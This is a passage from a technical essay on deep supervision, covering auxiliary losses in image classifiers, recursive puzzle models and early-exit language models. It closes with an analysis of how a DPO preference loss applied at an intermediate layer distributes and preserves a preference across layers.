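The copying solution would also be a poor model of a deeper value. If a language model's tenth layer reached the required preference margin and its later layers passed it on unchanged, the model would satisfy the lemma. It would have the preference early, but no later layer would build on it.

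### From vanishing gradients to regularisation

Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by a factor at each layer it passes. If each factor were one half, the gradient would shrink to about a millionth of its size twenty layers below the output. A loss placed ten layers below the output would reach the same weights with its gradient reduced to only about a thousandth, making it about a thousand times larger than the gradient from the output. This is the *vanishing-gradient* argument for deep supervision. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues measured 4.55 times as much variance in the first layer's gradients with companion losses as without.

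The same argument partly motivated the auxiliary heads in GoogLeNet, the 22-layer network with which a Google team won the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes two heads, attached after the third and sixth of the network's nine main modules. Each head predicted the category, and its loss counted with a weight of 0.3. The team discarded both heads after training. They expected the heads to help lower layers learn features that distinguish the categories, to strengthen the gradient and to regularise the network, but did not test these effects separately. *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (Li and Chen, 2020) puts the reported gain from the heads at around 0.5 per cent.

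Wang, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision*, give the best evidence that the gradient problem was real. They trained a network with eight convolutional layers for 10 to 50 steps, measured the average gradient at each layer, and added a head after the fourth layer, where the gradient fell below $10^{-7}$. The head made the gradients in the layers below it much larger. With the head, *top-1 error* on ImageNet (how often the model's first choice is wrong) was 33.8 per cent instead of 34.7, and training took 65 epochs instead of 80.

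But vanishing gradients cannot easily explain that difference. The network without a head also trained successfully, because Wang and colleagues had started it from the weights of a shallower trained network. They also faded out the head's loss by repeatedly multiplying its weight by $1-t/N$. If this happens once per epoch, the weight falls from 0.3 to about 0.12 after ten epochs and to 0.008 after twenty. For most of the training, the network with the head was therefore learning almost entirely from the output loss. Wang and colleagues describe deep supervision as a form of regularisation that leads to better solutions.

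Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, then re-examined the heads on successors of GoogLeNet. If a head helps by strengthening gradients, it should speed up early training, but they found no such effect. Accuracy rose almost identically with and without a head until both networks were performing well. The network with the head pulled ahead only near the end of training and settled at a slightly higher accuracy. Removing the lower of GoogLeNet's two heads did not harm the final quality. They concluded that the heads act as a regulariser, and that the original idea that they help low-level features develop was "most likely misplaced".

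As further support, they point out that the main classifier did better when the head contained dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, or *batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images. Extending batch normalisation to the head's fully connected layer cut the top-1 error from 21.6 to 21.2 per cent. The top-5 error, which counts an image as wrong only if the right category is not among the model's five best guesses, fell from 5.8 to 5.6 per cent. Both networks in that comparison had a head and only the normalisation differed, so Li and Chen are wrong to cite the 0.4 points as the gain from having a head. For comparison, label smoothing, a regulariser that changes only the target at the output, cut the top-1 error from 23.1 to 22.8 per cent in the same series of experiments.

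I don't think the 2015 result refutes the gradient argument for the original GoogLeNet. The newer networks already used batch normalisation, which does much to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding, so an auxiliary head could add little. The head in the final design also sits after the eighth of ten modules, too close to the output to give the first layers a much shorter path to a loss.

### When an early loss hurts the final answer

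Lee and colleagues had considered the risk that training every layer to classify might interfere with the final result, and saw no sign of it in their fairly shallow networks. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017) found this interference in deeper networks in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*. They wanted networks that could stop early on easy images, which requires classifiers at intermediate layers. To test for interference, they added a single intermediate classifier at one of six positions, weighted its loss equally with the output loss, and measured the final classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

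Adding an intermediate classifier to a ResNet reduced its final accuracy by up to 7 per cent, with larger drops when the classifier was placed earlier. Huang and colleagues suggest that the early loss trains layers to keep features useful for an immediate answer and discard information that later layers need. An early layer might, for instance, learn to separate ships from horses by background colour and lose the fine edges that later layers would have used to recognise hulls and legs.

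DenseNets, a second type of network, suffered much less. In a ResNet each layer adds its output to a running total, whereas in a DenseNet each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers side by side. If one layer discards information, later layers can still get it from the layers before it. *Channel selection using Gumbel Softmax* (2018) reports the same contrast between the two types. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (2016), which introduced the DenseNet, describes the network's short connections as a kind of implicit deep supervision, since the output loss reaches every layer by a short path. *Log-DenseNet* (2017) reports that intermediate losses made no difference to the original DenseNet but helped training converge once most of the connections were removed, which fits this description well.

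Transformers have the additive structure of the ResNet, so a layer can erase something from the residual stream by adding its negative, and later layers then have no direct connection to the earlier version. The ResNet result is therefore the more relevant warning for an intermediate preference loss, although a language model's stream is far wider than that of a small image classifier and may have room for both kinds of feature. The equal weighting probably also made the result worse, since GoogLeNet's heads were weighted at only 0.3 each. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) also warn, in *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision*, that supervising too many layers can make a network converge too quickly and generalise worse.

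### Giving the early layers a different task

Early layers can do badly when they have to produce the final answer. To address this, Li and Chen built each side branch from several blocks like those of the main network, so that the layer underneath doesn't have to separate the categories by itself. They also added a matching loss that pushes the predictions of every pair of branches towards each other. They were concerned that the gradients from different heads can cancel in the layers the heads share. For example, if one loss would raise a weight by 0.2 and another would lower it by 0.2, the weight doesn't change.

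For small random changes of variance $\sigma^2$ in the shared features, they derive that the matching loss for two branches with predictions $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ contains the term

$$-\sigma^2\,\frac{\nabla\phi_2\cdot\nabla\phi_1}{\phi_1},$$

which is lower when both predictions respond to a change in the features in the same way. The derivation omits curvature terms of the same order in $\sigma$, so it supports the intuition more than it proves the effect.

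*Contrastive Deep Supervision* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) replaced the category loss at the intermediate layers with a *contrastive* loss, which pulls together the vectors of two altered copies of the same image (with changed colours, for example) and pushes apart those of different images. The early layers thus learn which changes to ignore, and only the output is trained to name the object. The table gives top-1 errors on ImageNet for this method and for plain deep supervision, which uses category losses at the intermediate layers.

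| Network | New method | Output loss only | Plain deep supervision | New method's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Matching branches | 30.05 | 29.73 | 28.71 |
| ResNet-50 | Matching branches | 23.99 | 23.87 | 23.43 |
| ResNet-152 | Matching branches | 21.89 | 21.60 | 20.81 |
| ResNet-18 | Contrastive loss | 30.79 | 30.46 | 27.15 |
| ResNet-50 | Contrastive loss | 24.70 | 24.63 | 21.75 |

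Plain deep supervision raised these networks' scores by only 0.07 to 0.33 points. When Zhang and colleagues reused the ResNet-50 networks for object detection with two detectors, those trained with plain deep supervision scored 0.1 and 0.2 points below the baseline, while those trained with the contrastive loss scored 0.9 and 0.8 points above it.

Both groups describe their methods as regularisers, and their training results support this. A ResNet-18 trained with the contrastive loss ended with a higher classification loss on the training data than the baseline, 0.025 against 0.005, but was more accurate on new images. Li and Chen likewise found that branch matching lowered training accuracy and raised validation accuracy. The position of the extra loss made little difference to accuracy. With one matched branch, a ResNet-18 had an error of 29.28 or 29.25 per cent, depending on where the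 branch started. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues tried four placements for the auxiliary heads, including only the shallower and only the deeper layers, and accuracy stayed between 80.99 and 81.31 per cent.

The content of the loss mattered a lot, however, which the simplest version of the regularisation reading does not predict. On ResNet-50, the contrastive loss added nearly three points, while the category loss added less than a tenth of a point. Some of that difference may come from the additional altered copies of each image, and Zhang and colleagues used a variant of the contrastive loss that relies on category labels in part of their experiments. Even so, the result gives little support to the deepening reading, because the early layers were most useful to the final classifier when their own loss did not train them to produce the final answer. By analogy, training the lower layers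 of a language model to recognise who might be harmed by a request, for example, could improve its preferences more than adding a copy of the preference loss.

### After normalisation and residual connections

AISTATS, which published *Deeply-Supervised Nets* in 2015, gave it a Test of Time award in 2025. In their award talk, *Beyond the Final Layer*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) kept both explanations but applied them to networks of different depths. They say deep supervision strongly regularises relatively shallow networks, reducing test error, and greatly relieves the vanishing-gradient problem in deeper ones. They also list later uses, including image segmentation and networks that can stop early. Recursive models, which run the same layers repeatedly, are another example.

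The effect of auxiliary losses seems to depend less on depth than on whether gradients reach the lower layers without help, and since 2015 they usually do. Szegedy and colleagues found that auxiliary losses regularised a 42-layer network with batch normalisation but did not speed up its early training. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* reports healthy gradients even in plain deep networks once they use batch normalisation, and argues that vanishing gradients are unlikely to cause their remaining difficulties. It also introduced the ResNet's residual connections, with which a 34-layer network beat an 18-layer one by 2.8 points.

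A residual layer computes $h+F(h)$, so its derivative is $I+F'(h)$, where $I$ is the identity. The identity term lets the gradient pass back through the layer without shrinking, however small $F'$ is. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) shows that batch normalisation and residual connections reinforce each other, because normalisation makes each block's contribution $F(h)$ small at the start of training, so signals mostly follow the direct path. Scaling down those contributions also made deep residual networks trainable without normalisation.

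A network can train well without using its early layers. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes a 128-layer digit classifier, made deliberately too deep, that became trainable when the experimenters added one long connection around its first half. Probes then showed that no useful signal passed through that half. Solving the gradient problem therefore doesn't ensure that the early layers contribute anything, and an intermediate loss could still affect whether they do.

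Auxiliary losses still speed up training in some specialised uses. *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy* (2025), a study of outlining structures in microscope images, reports that deep supervision cut the epochs needed to approach final performance by 30 per cent, and attributes this to stronger gradients in the first five epochs. In most classifiers, conflict between the losses is now the more pressing problem. In *LION-DG*, Kim (2026) tried to reduce it by setting the weights of the auxiliary heads to zero at the start. A head's gradient passes through the head's weights to reach the rest of the network, so the rest of the network initially learns only from the output loss, and the head's influence then grows during training. In small tests with three runs each, a DenseNet reached a fixed training accuracy 8.3 per cent sooner, but its final accuracy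 did not improve, and a ResNet's final accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.4 to 87.2 per cent.

Large language models have residual connections and layer normalisation throughout, and preference training starts from a network that already works, so there is little vanishing-gradient problem for an intermediate preference loss to fix. The loss could still conflict with later layers. This conflict can begin at the first step if the loss passes through the model's own unembedding matrix, because that matrix's weights are far from zero and the lower layers therefore receive the gradient immediately.

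## Losses at every step of recursive and early-exit models

The clearest recent gains from deep supervision come from *recursive models*, small networks that apply the same few layers to a problem repeatedly. The research lab Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) in June 2025, and *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) simplified it into the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). HRM has 27 million parameters, and most versions of TRM have 5 or 7 million. Both learn from small sets of puzzles, without pretraining. One such set, Sudoku-Extreme, has only 1,000 Sudokus for training (plus shuffled copies of them) and about 423,000 for testing. In ARC-AGI-1, each task shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of a pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

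### The training loop

A recursive model carries an internal state $z$, from which an output head can read a complete answer at any time. One run of the network that updates this state, often with several inner repetitions, is a *segment*. Each segment has its own loss:

$$z_{i+1}=F\big(\mathrm{sg}(z_i),\,x\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{i+1}=\ell\big(\mathrm{head}(z_{i+1}),\,y\big).$$

Here $x$ is the puzzle, $y$ its solution and $\mathrm{sg}$ the same stop-gradient as in the detached-head control. The network runs a segment, and the training program scores the answer against the whole solution, updates the weights and detaches the state. The next segment starts from that state but sends no gradient back to earlier segments. The process stops after 16 segments, or sooner if a small extra output predicts that the answer is right.

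With detaching, the program backpropagates through 16 segments per puzzle, instead of the 1 + 2 + … + 16 = 136 it would need if the gradient of every loss ran back to the first segment. *RecRec* (2026), which uses the same kind of loop to recommend products, points out that detaching also means each round has to improve whatever state it receives and cannot co-adapt with earlier rounds. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, see this as a drawback because training then pushes every segment to solve the whole puzzle in one go.

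Supervising successive steps differs from supervising different layers because a recursive model uses the same weights in every segment. The loss after segment 3 therefore also changes what the network does in segment 16, whereas a loss at layer 3 of an ordinary network does not train the later layers. A recursive model also has no separate lower layers for information to move into. In image classifiers with auxiliary heads, the early layers also received a gradient from the output, which could train them to prepare something for later layers. Detaching each segment from the next removes that gradient. Each segment is in effect another training example with the same puzzle and a different starting state, so the method resembles data augmentation, a standard regulariser.

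### Removing parts of the models

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports ablations, which are experiments that remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. When the researchers replaced HRM's network with an ordinary transformer of the same size, accuracy fell by only about 5 points. The number of segments mattered much more. Allowing a second segment in training raised accuracy by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. In Jolicoeur-Martineau's summary of the results, deep supervision raised accuracy from 19 to 39 per cent, while HRM's two-level recursion within each segment raised it from 35.7 to 39.0 per cent. A blog post from MIT's Poggio Lab likewise reports that eight layers in a plain loop do about as well on Sudoku as HRM's two-level design.

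The doubling is hard to interpret because a model with more segments has both more losses and more computation. A better control would run all the segments and put a loss only after the last. But ARC Prize found that a model trained with up to 16 segments and limited to one at test time still scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. Most of the 20-point gain therefore remained with a single pass. This fits regularisation, or at least better training, more than it fits a longer chain of reasoning.

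TRM raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from HRM's 55.0 per cent to 87.4 per cent. It has two internal states, one for the current answer and one for intermediate work. All of Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations in the table keep deep supervision, so they show how much other parts of the design contribute.

| Change to TRM | Test accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4 |
| Separate networks for updating the two states | 82.4 |
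| No averaging of the weights over training | 79.9 |
| Four layers instead of two, with fewer repetitions | 79.5 |
| Fewer repetitions within each segment | 73.7 |
| One internal state instead of two | 71.9 |
| Gradient through only the end of each segment | 56.5 |

The largest drop comes from shortening the gradient's path within a segment. This is some evidence against the old argument that deep supervision works by giving the weights a shorter path to a loss. The network with more layers also did worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes this to overfitting on so little data, and suspects that overfitting may also explain why recursion beats a larger network, though no theory yet supports this.

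In *Random Recursive Models*, Mohamud and Ravanelli (October 2026) built a recursive model from a pool of layers, usually two, and picked a layer at random for each step. They reported that deep supervision helps optimisation and "seems to be a main driver of performance" on Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-1. Without it, their model memorised the Sudoku training data and generalised poorly, although they give no accuracy for that run. This is strong evidence for the regularisation reading, because the model could fit the training puzzles without deep supervision's extra losses and needed them only to do well on new puzzles.

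On Maze-Hard, which asks for the shortest path through a 30 by 30 maze, Mohamud and Ravanelli trained a model with a single loss after 16 steps. It solved 82.9 per cent of the test mazes, and 87.1 per cent when it ran for 24 steps. TRM, with deep supervision, had solved 85.3 per cent. So a network can learn a computation that keeps improving with more steps even if no intermediate step has a loss, which counts against the idea that intermediate losses are what make a computation deeper.

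Deep supervision isn't always enough to prevent overfitting, however. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, kept it but gave TRM a single state with a plain update. The model solved more than 99 per cent of its training Sudokus and only 52.5 to 57.4 per cent of the test Sudokus. They then updated the parts of the state at different speeds,

$$s\leftarrow(1-a)\odot s+a\odot f(s,x),$$

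where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. At a rate $a$ of 1, the new output replaces the old value completely, while at the slowest rate, 1/49, the value moves only about 2 per cent of the way towards the new output. The output head reads only the slower half of the state, because otherwise the network could reduce the loss through the fast half alone. With random variation of the rates during training as well, the model beat their own TRM baseline by 3.8 points.

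Glass and colleagues present these changes as ways to stabilise and regularise training. The changes also illustrate a risk for intermediate preference losses. If the head takes the whole vector at a middle layer as input, training may lower the loss by changing whichever part of the vector most easily affects the head, without much change to what later layers use.

### Deeper computation or an earlier answer?

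Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025), in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, recorded a public TRM checkpoint's answer after each of its four latent cycles, or updates of the internal state. It solved 153 of the 400 evaluation tasks (38.25 per cent) after the first cycle and 162 (40.50 per cent) after the fourth, so the first cycle reached 94.4 per cent of the final accuracy. Running the model for six cycles made no further difference.

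These cycles appear to be smaller than the segments that have their own losses, but Mohamud and Ravanelli found much the same with segments. Their ARC-AGI-1 model, trained with up to 32 segments, scored 47.38 per cent at test time with all 32 and 45.79 per cent with two.

On ARC-AGI-1, deep supervision seems to help the network reach its answer earlier more than it deepens the computation. This is expected when every loss compares the output with the complete solution, because a network that has the correct answer after one segment also has a low loss at every later segment. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that supervising many steps may still be important for learning a good first step. A preference loss at every layer might similarly make the preference appear in earlier layers without making the later layers build on it.

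The shallow recursion may also come from how these models learn ARC tasks. Each task has an identifier, and when Roye-Azar and colleagues replaced it with a blank or random one, accuracy fell to zero. ARC Prize found that HRM still scored 31 per cent, down from 41, when trained only on the example pairs of the evaluation tasks. A model that has already learned a task's rule in training may have little left to work out at test time.

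Later steps matter more in Sudoku. Qasim and Zhang (2025) estimate in *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* that TRM takes an average of 3.8 segments per Sudoku-Extreme puzzle. Mohamud and Ravanelli's model improved from 87.2 to 89.2 per cent when each segment applied 32 layers instead of the 21 used in training. But Ren and Liu give reasons to doubt that HRM refines its answer step by step. Although its loss falls smoothly from segment to segment when averaged over many Sudokus, the loss on a single puzzle typically stays flat for many segments and then suddenly drops to zero, which they describe as guessing.

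Although HRM was trained with a loss after every segment, it did not reliably keep a correct answer. It could fail on a Sudoku with one empty cell, and on very easy puzzles it kept a stable answer only about 75 per cent of the time. Ren and Liu attribute these failures to the training, which gave each segment extremely hard puzzles and rarely nearly finished ones. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles eliminated the failures and raised accuracy on the hard test set from 55.0 to 59.9 per cent.

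Most of the training signal also comes from the early segments. Qasim and Zhang estimate that the gradient shrinks about 300-fold between the first segment and the sixteenth. They therefore gave each segment 0.7 times the weight of the one before, so the first gets about 30 per cent of the total and the last well under 1 per cent. Training then ran 1.61 times as fast. The effect on accuracy is unclear. For the full method, which also starts training with fewer repetitions, they report both 86.02 and 82.76 per cent, compared with 86.65 for ordinary TRM. The small late gradients are further evidence that deep supervision mainly shapes the first few answers.

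### Early exits in language models

*Early-exit* language models have losses at different layers, which makes them a closer parallel to an intermediate preference loss. Their purpose is speed. If a middle layer already predicts the next token with confidence, the model can stop there and skip the remaining layers. To make the middle layers usable, developers train on a weighted sum of losses,

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} w_\ell\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{head}(h_\ell),\,y\big),$$

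where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting the correct token $y$.

The weights vary widely. *BitSkip* (2025) weights its early-exit loss towards early layers, so in its 12-layer model the first layer gets 32 per cent of the weight and the last under 3 per cent. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (2026), which applies the idea to text classification, gives the last layer a weight of 0.8 and every earlier layer 0.1. Although each earlier layer's weight is small, in a 32-layer model they would together have almost four times the weight of the last.

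Adding classifiers at earlier layers reduced the final accuracy of some image networks, but the harm seems smaller in language models. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, trained versions of Google's Gemma model that run the same layers twice. Putting a small weight on the loss after the first run greatly improved the intermediate predictions without harming the final ones. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) compares its full early-exit loss with ordinary cross-entropy and describes the effect on the final layer as "very insignificant". If better early predictions helped the later layers, the final predictions should improve, but neither work reports that they did.

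Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, tested this in more detail. They pretrained models with 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters that run one block of layers up to eight times per token. After each iteration $t$, a small *halting head* gives a probability, from which one can compute the probability $p_t$ that the token stops exactly there. They compared two losses:

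$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{mixture}}=\ell\Big(y,\ \mathrm{head}\Big(\sum_t p_t h_t\Big)\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}}=\sum_t p_t\,\ell\big(y,\ \mathrm{head}(h_t)\big).$$

The first version scores only a weighted mixture of all the states, and the second scores each state separately. Both also include a penalty that favours stopping early.

When a model trained on the mixture had to predict from a single state, its error rose by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, close to the 0.24 gap between the smallest and largest models. Scoring every iteration solved the problem, but only with a strong penalty in favour of early stops. The output layers may be unable to make good use of a state that no loss has scored. No model in the study clearly beat one that always ran eight iterations and had a loss only at the end. The extra losses made earlier answers usable, but Wu and colleagues found no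 sign that they improved the final answer.

Regularisation can explain why deep supervision helps puzzle solvers much more than it helps the final output of these language models. TRM has about 5,000 parameters for every original training Sudoku, so it can easily memorise them. Wu and colleagues trained on 76 to 79 tokens of text per parameter, so their models had much less room to memorise and a regulariser had less memorisation to prevent. Preference data sets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, so an intermediate preference loss might well improve results on new pairs by reducing memorisation, without deepening the model's values.

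### Later agreement after post-training

Ordinary post-training seems to push a model's decisions towards the last layers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to every layer of various models and measured how closely the resulting logits matched the final ones. In Qwen3-4B, the match came at later layers after instruction tuning. Pretraining had a similar effect on Pythia-12B. Early in training, the similarity rose steadily from layer to layer, but by the end it stayed low through the middle layers and rose mostly near the last layer.

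To compare models, they gave each layer $\ell$ a score that combines its similarity to the final layer, $S_\ell$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with the share of layers that an exit there would save:

$$A_\ell=S_\ell^{\,\alpha}\left(\frac{L-\ell}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two, and a model's score is the average over its layers. Llama 2 7B scored 0.52 and the newer Llama 3 8B scored 0.46. A version of Llama 3 8B trained for early exits scored 0.54, so losses at intermediate layers can make those layers resemble the final output sooner. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.59 without such training, so a high score doesn't require it. Early exits saved very little computation in practice. Even when the exit rule was given each layer's similarity to the final output in advance, Llama 3 8B could skip only 0.18 per cent of its layers on a broad knowledge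 test while keeping the loss of accuracy within 5 per cent.

The Qwen3 comparison involves only one pair of models, and instruction tuning covers much more than preferences. A change of format in the middle layers could also explain the later match, but Belrose and colleagues found hardly any such change after fine-tuning an older model, so a real shift towards later layers is plausible. If the shift is real, an intermediate loss could increase layer depth well beyond what preference training achieves with a loss only at the output. That loss would also work against the usual effect of post-training, which could make conflicts with the later layers more likely.

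## What a preference loss at an intermediate layer changes

In a simplified model that ignores layer normalisation, a preference loss at a middle layer could counter the shift of decisions towards the last layers. The preference margin in this model is a sum with one term for each layer. A loss at the output constrains only the total, while adding a loss at layer $k$ also constrains the sum of the terms up to layer $k$.

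### The margin as a sum over layers

Suppose the preferred and rejected answers are single tokens, $a$ and $b$, and let $u_a$ and $u_b$ be their columns in the unembedding matrix. Without normalisation, the logit of $a$ is $u_a\cdot h_L$. Since $h_L$ is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added, the logit splits into one term per layer. This technique is called *direct logit attribution*. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use it, with the same simplification, in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* to find attention heads that favour a user's request over a conflicting instruction from the developer.

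The probabilities of $a$ and $b$ have the same softmax denominator, which cancels in their ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi(b\mid x)}=(u_a-u_b)\cdot h_L .$$

DPO compares this quantity with its value in the reference model. If both models have the same unembedding matrix and the same starting vectors for the tokens, the starting vectors cancel as well. What remains is

$$m_L=\sum_{i=1}^{L}c_i,\qquad c_i=\beta\,(u_a-u_b)\cdot\big(\Delta_i-\Delta_i^{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

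where $\Delta_i$ is the vector that layer $i$ adds to the residual stream. The contribution $c_i$ measures how far training has changed layer $i$'s direct support for the preferred answer. ($m_L$ is the preference margin times $\beta$. In the examples below $\beta$ is 1, so the two are the same.) Reading both models at layer $k$ instead of at the output gives the partial sum $m_k=c_1+\dots+c_k$.

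The formula is only approximate for longer answers, because once the two answers diverge, the model is predicting from two different texts and the denominators no longer cancel. But a running total is still a fair picture. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) cites considerable evidence that models build up their final logits gradually, through many components, and can still be relatively accurate without the last layer.

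### Three models with the same final margin

In terms of $m$, the DPO loss for one pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. Take a network of four layers and add a loss at layer 2, with a weight of 0.9 on the output and 0.1 on the added loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=0.9\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-m_4}\big)+0.1\,\log\!\big(1+e^{-m_2}\big).$$

The table compares three networks that all end with a margin of 4.

| Network | Contributions of layers 1 to 4 | Margin at layer 2 | Margin at output | Output loss alone | Combined loss |
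|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.086 |
| Even | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Peaked | (0, 6, −2, 0) | 6 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

The output loss is the same for these networks. The combined loss penalises the late network, as someone who wanted greater layer depth would hope, but it is lowest for the peaked network, in which layer 3 removes a third of what layer 2 built up. So a low combined loss doesn't mean that the later layers preserve the preference, let alone build on it.

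The combined loss allows the peak but would not produce it. Without the −2 at layer 3, the output margin would be 6 and the combined loss only 0.0025, so training on this pair pushes that −2 upwards. A peak in a real network must therefore have a cause outside the simplified model. A threshold like the one in *Deeply-Supervised Nets* would at least remove the advantage of a high peak. If the added loss counted only above 0.13, the even and peaked networks would both have a combined loss of 0.016, because the loss at layer 2 is below 0.13 in each.

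### After the output loss has levelled off

*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) gives a pair's weight in a DPO update as $\sigma(-m)$, where $m$ is the margin. At a margin of 4, the weight is only 0.018, so ordinary DPO has almost stopped learning from the pair.

With the combined loss, layers 3 and 4 each receive a push of $0.9\,\sigma(-m_4)$, and layers 1 and 2 receive the same push plus $0.1\,\sigma(-m_2)$.

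| Network | Push on layers 1 and 2 | Push on layers 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.450 |
| Late (0, 0, 0, 4) | 0.066 | 0.016 |
| Even (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| Peaked (0, 6, −2, 0) | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The added loss supplies only a tenth of the gradient to the lower layers at the start of training, but three quarters of it late in training. An intermediate loss with a small weight therefore has most of its distinctive effect after the output loss has levelled off, when it keeps training the lower layers on pairs that the output already ranks correctly.

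A preference loss at an intermediate layer also changes which pairs influence training most. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained two versions of GPT-2 with ordinary DPO and measured the total weight each of 1,000 pairs received. The most heavily weighted tenth of the pairs held about 11 per cent of the total at first and 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 passes through the data, because the easy pairs had come to receive little weight. An intermediate loss would give weight again to the easy pairs that the middle layer still ranks badly. That could regularise the training, since the lower layers would have to fit more of the data than the few hardest pairs.

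A preference loss at an intermediate layer strengthens the preference in the earlier layers without moving it out of the later ones. The loss never pushes layer 4's contribution down, so the late network keeps its margin of 4 there and gains some at layers 1 and 2. It doesn't turn into the even network, and its total margin ends up larger than before, which is another reason to match runs on final loss.

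The intermediate loss may also have little effect on how the margin is divided among the layers. If all four contributions start at zero and are equally easy to change, small steps on the output loss alone lead to (1, 1, 1, 1), because that loss gives every contribution the same gradient. With the combined loss, the contributions are about (1.12, 1.12, 0.88, 0.88) when the output margin reaches 4. Real networks can end up like the late network only because their layers are not equally easy to change. For example, the later layers may have better features for judging an answer, in which case the intermediate loss has to train layers that are poorly suited to that task.

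### When later layers read what earlier layers wrote

Each layer computes its contribution from the residual stream, so later contributions depend on what earlier layers wrote there. *Direct logit attribution* (Wendler, 2024) distinguishes a component's direct effect on the logits from its indirect effect through all later computation. The sum of the $c_i$ counts only direct effects, so it can attribute to layer 4 an effect that depends on layer 2's output.

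Suppose layer 4 adds $w$ times layer 2's contribution, $c_2$, to what it contributes on its own. Raising $c_2$ by 1 then raises the output margin by $1+w$. Layer 4 doubles layer 2's effect if $w$ is 1 and cancels it if $w$ is −1. A preference that is deeper in an interesting sense would have a positive $w$. But the loss at layer 2 doesn't contain $w$, so only the output loss can train it, with a push of $0.9\,\sigma(-m_4)\,c_2$.

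This gives the deepening reading a mechanism. When layer 2 carries no preference, $c_2$ is zero and the later layers get no push to use it. Once an intermediate loss has made $c_2$ positive, the output loss starts to raise $w$. But this push weakens as the output margin grows. With $c_2=1$, it is 0.24 at a margin of 1 and 0.016 at a margin of 4. At a weight of 0.1, the intermediate loss makes little difference to the lower layers until the output margin is already large, and by then the later layers get almost no push to change. A larger weight early in training, like the fading companion losses in image classifiers, would fit this mechanism better than a constant small one.

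Research on later layers suggests that $w$ may often be negative. *Explorations of Self-Repair* discusses the hypothesis that each layer treats the current state as a guess at the output and reduces its error. On this view, many attention heads can do the same task. The first one to receive the signal does it, and probably also leaves a signal that the task is complete. A preference that appears earlier would then make the later layers do less. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) cites several studies of self-repair, in which later components compensate when researchers disable earlier ones.

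*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a mild natural case of the peaked network. In GPT-2 Small, certain late attention heads reduce a prediction that earlier heads have built up, though not by enough to change the model's top choice. When the experimenters disabled the earlier heads, the late heads suppressed less, and two of the late heads accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair on the task. If heads like these respond to preferred answers as they do to copied names, a stronger preference at layer 10 would lead to more suppression in later layers.

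Normalisation can produce a peak without any suppression, because it divides the vector by its size before the vector is multiplied by the unembedding matrix. If the vector is three times as large at the output as at layer 2, a contribution that counts as 6 at layer 2 counts as 2 at the output, even if no layer in between changes it.

### A later update at the last layer

Now suppose further fine-tuning lowers layer 4's contribution by 5 in each of the three networks. The late network becomes (0, 0, 0, −1), the even one (1, 1, 1, −4) and the peaked one (0, 6, −2, −5). The output margin is −1 in all three networks, so each now favours the rejected answer more than the reference model does, by the same amount.

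The same holds if the new training can change any layer, as long as its loss is applied at the output. That loss depends only on $m_4$, which is 4 in every case, and its gradient is the same for every layer. In the simplified model, persistence therefore depends on the size of the final margin and not on which layers supply it. After an update to layer 4, the margins at layer 2 are still 0, 2 and 6. A probe at layer 2 could therefore still find the preference in two of the networks, but their answers would not reflect it.

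A real network could differ if its later layers also relied on the earlier signal for other tasks, so that ignoring it would hurt performance on those tasks. The added loss does not itself create this dependence. Experiments are needed to test whether it arises, including some in which the attacker changes only the later layers.

### Kojima's intermediate DPO

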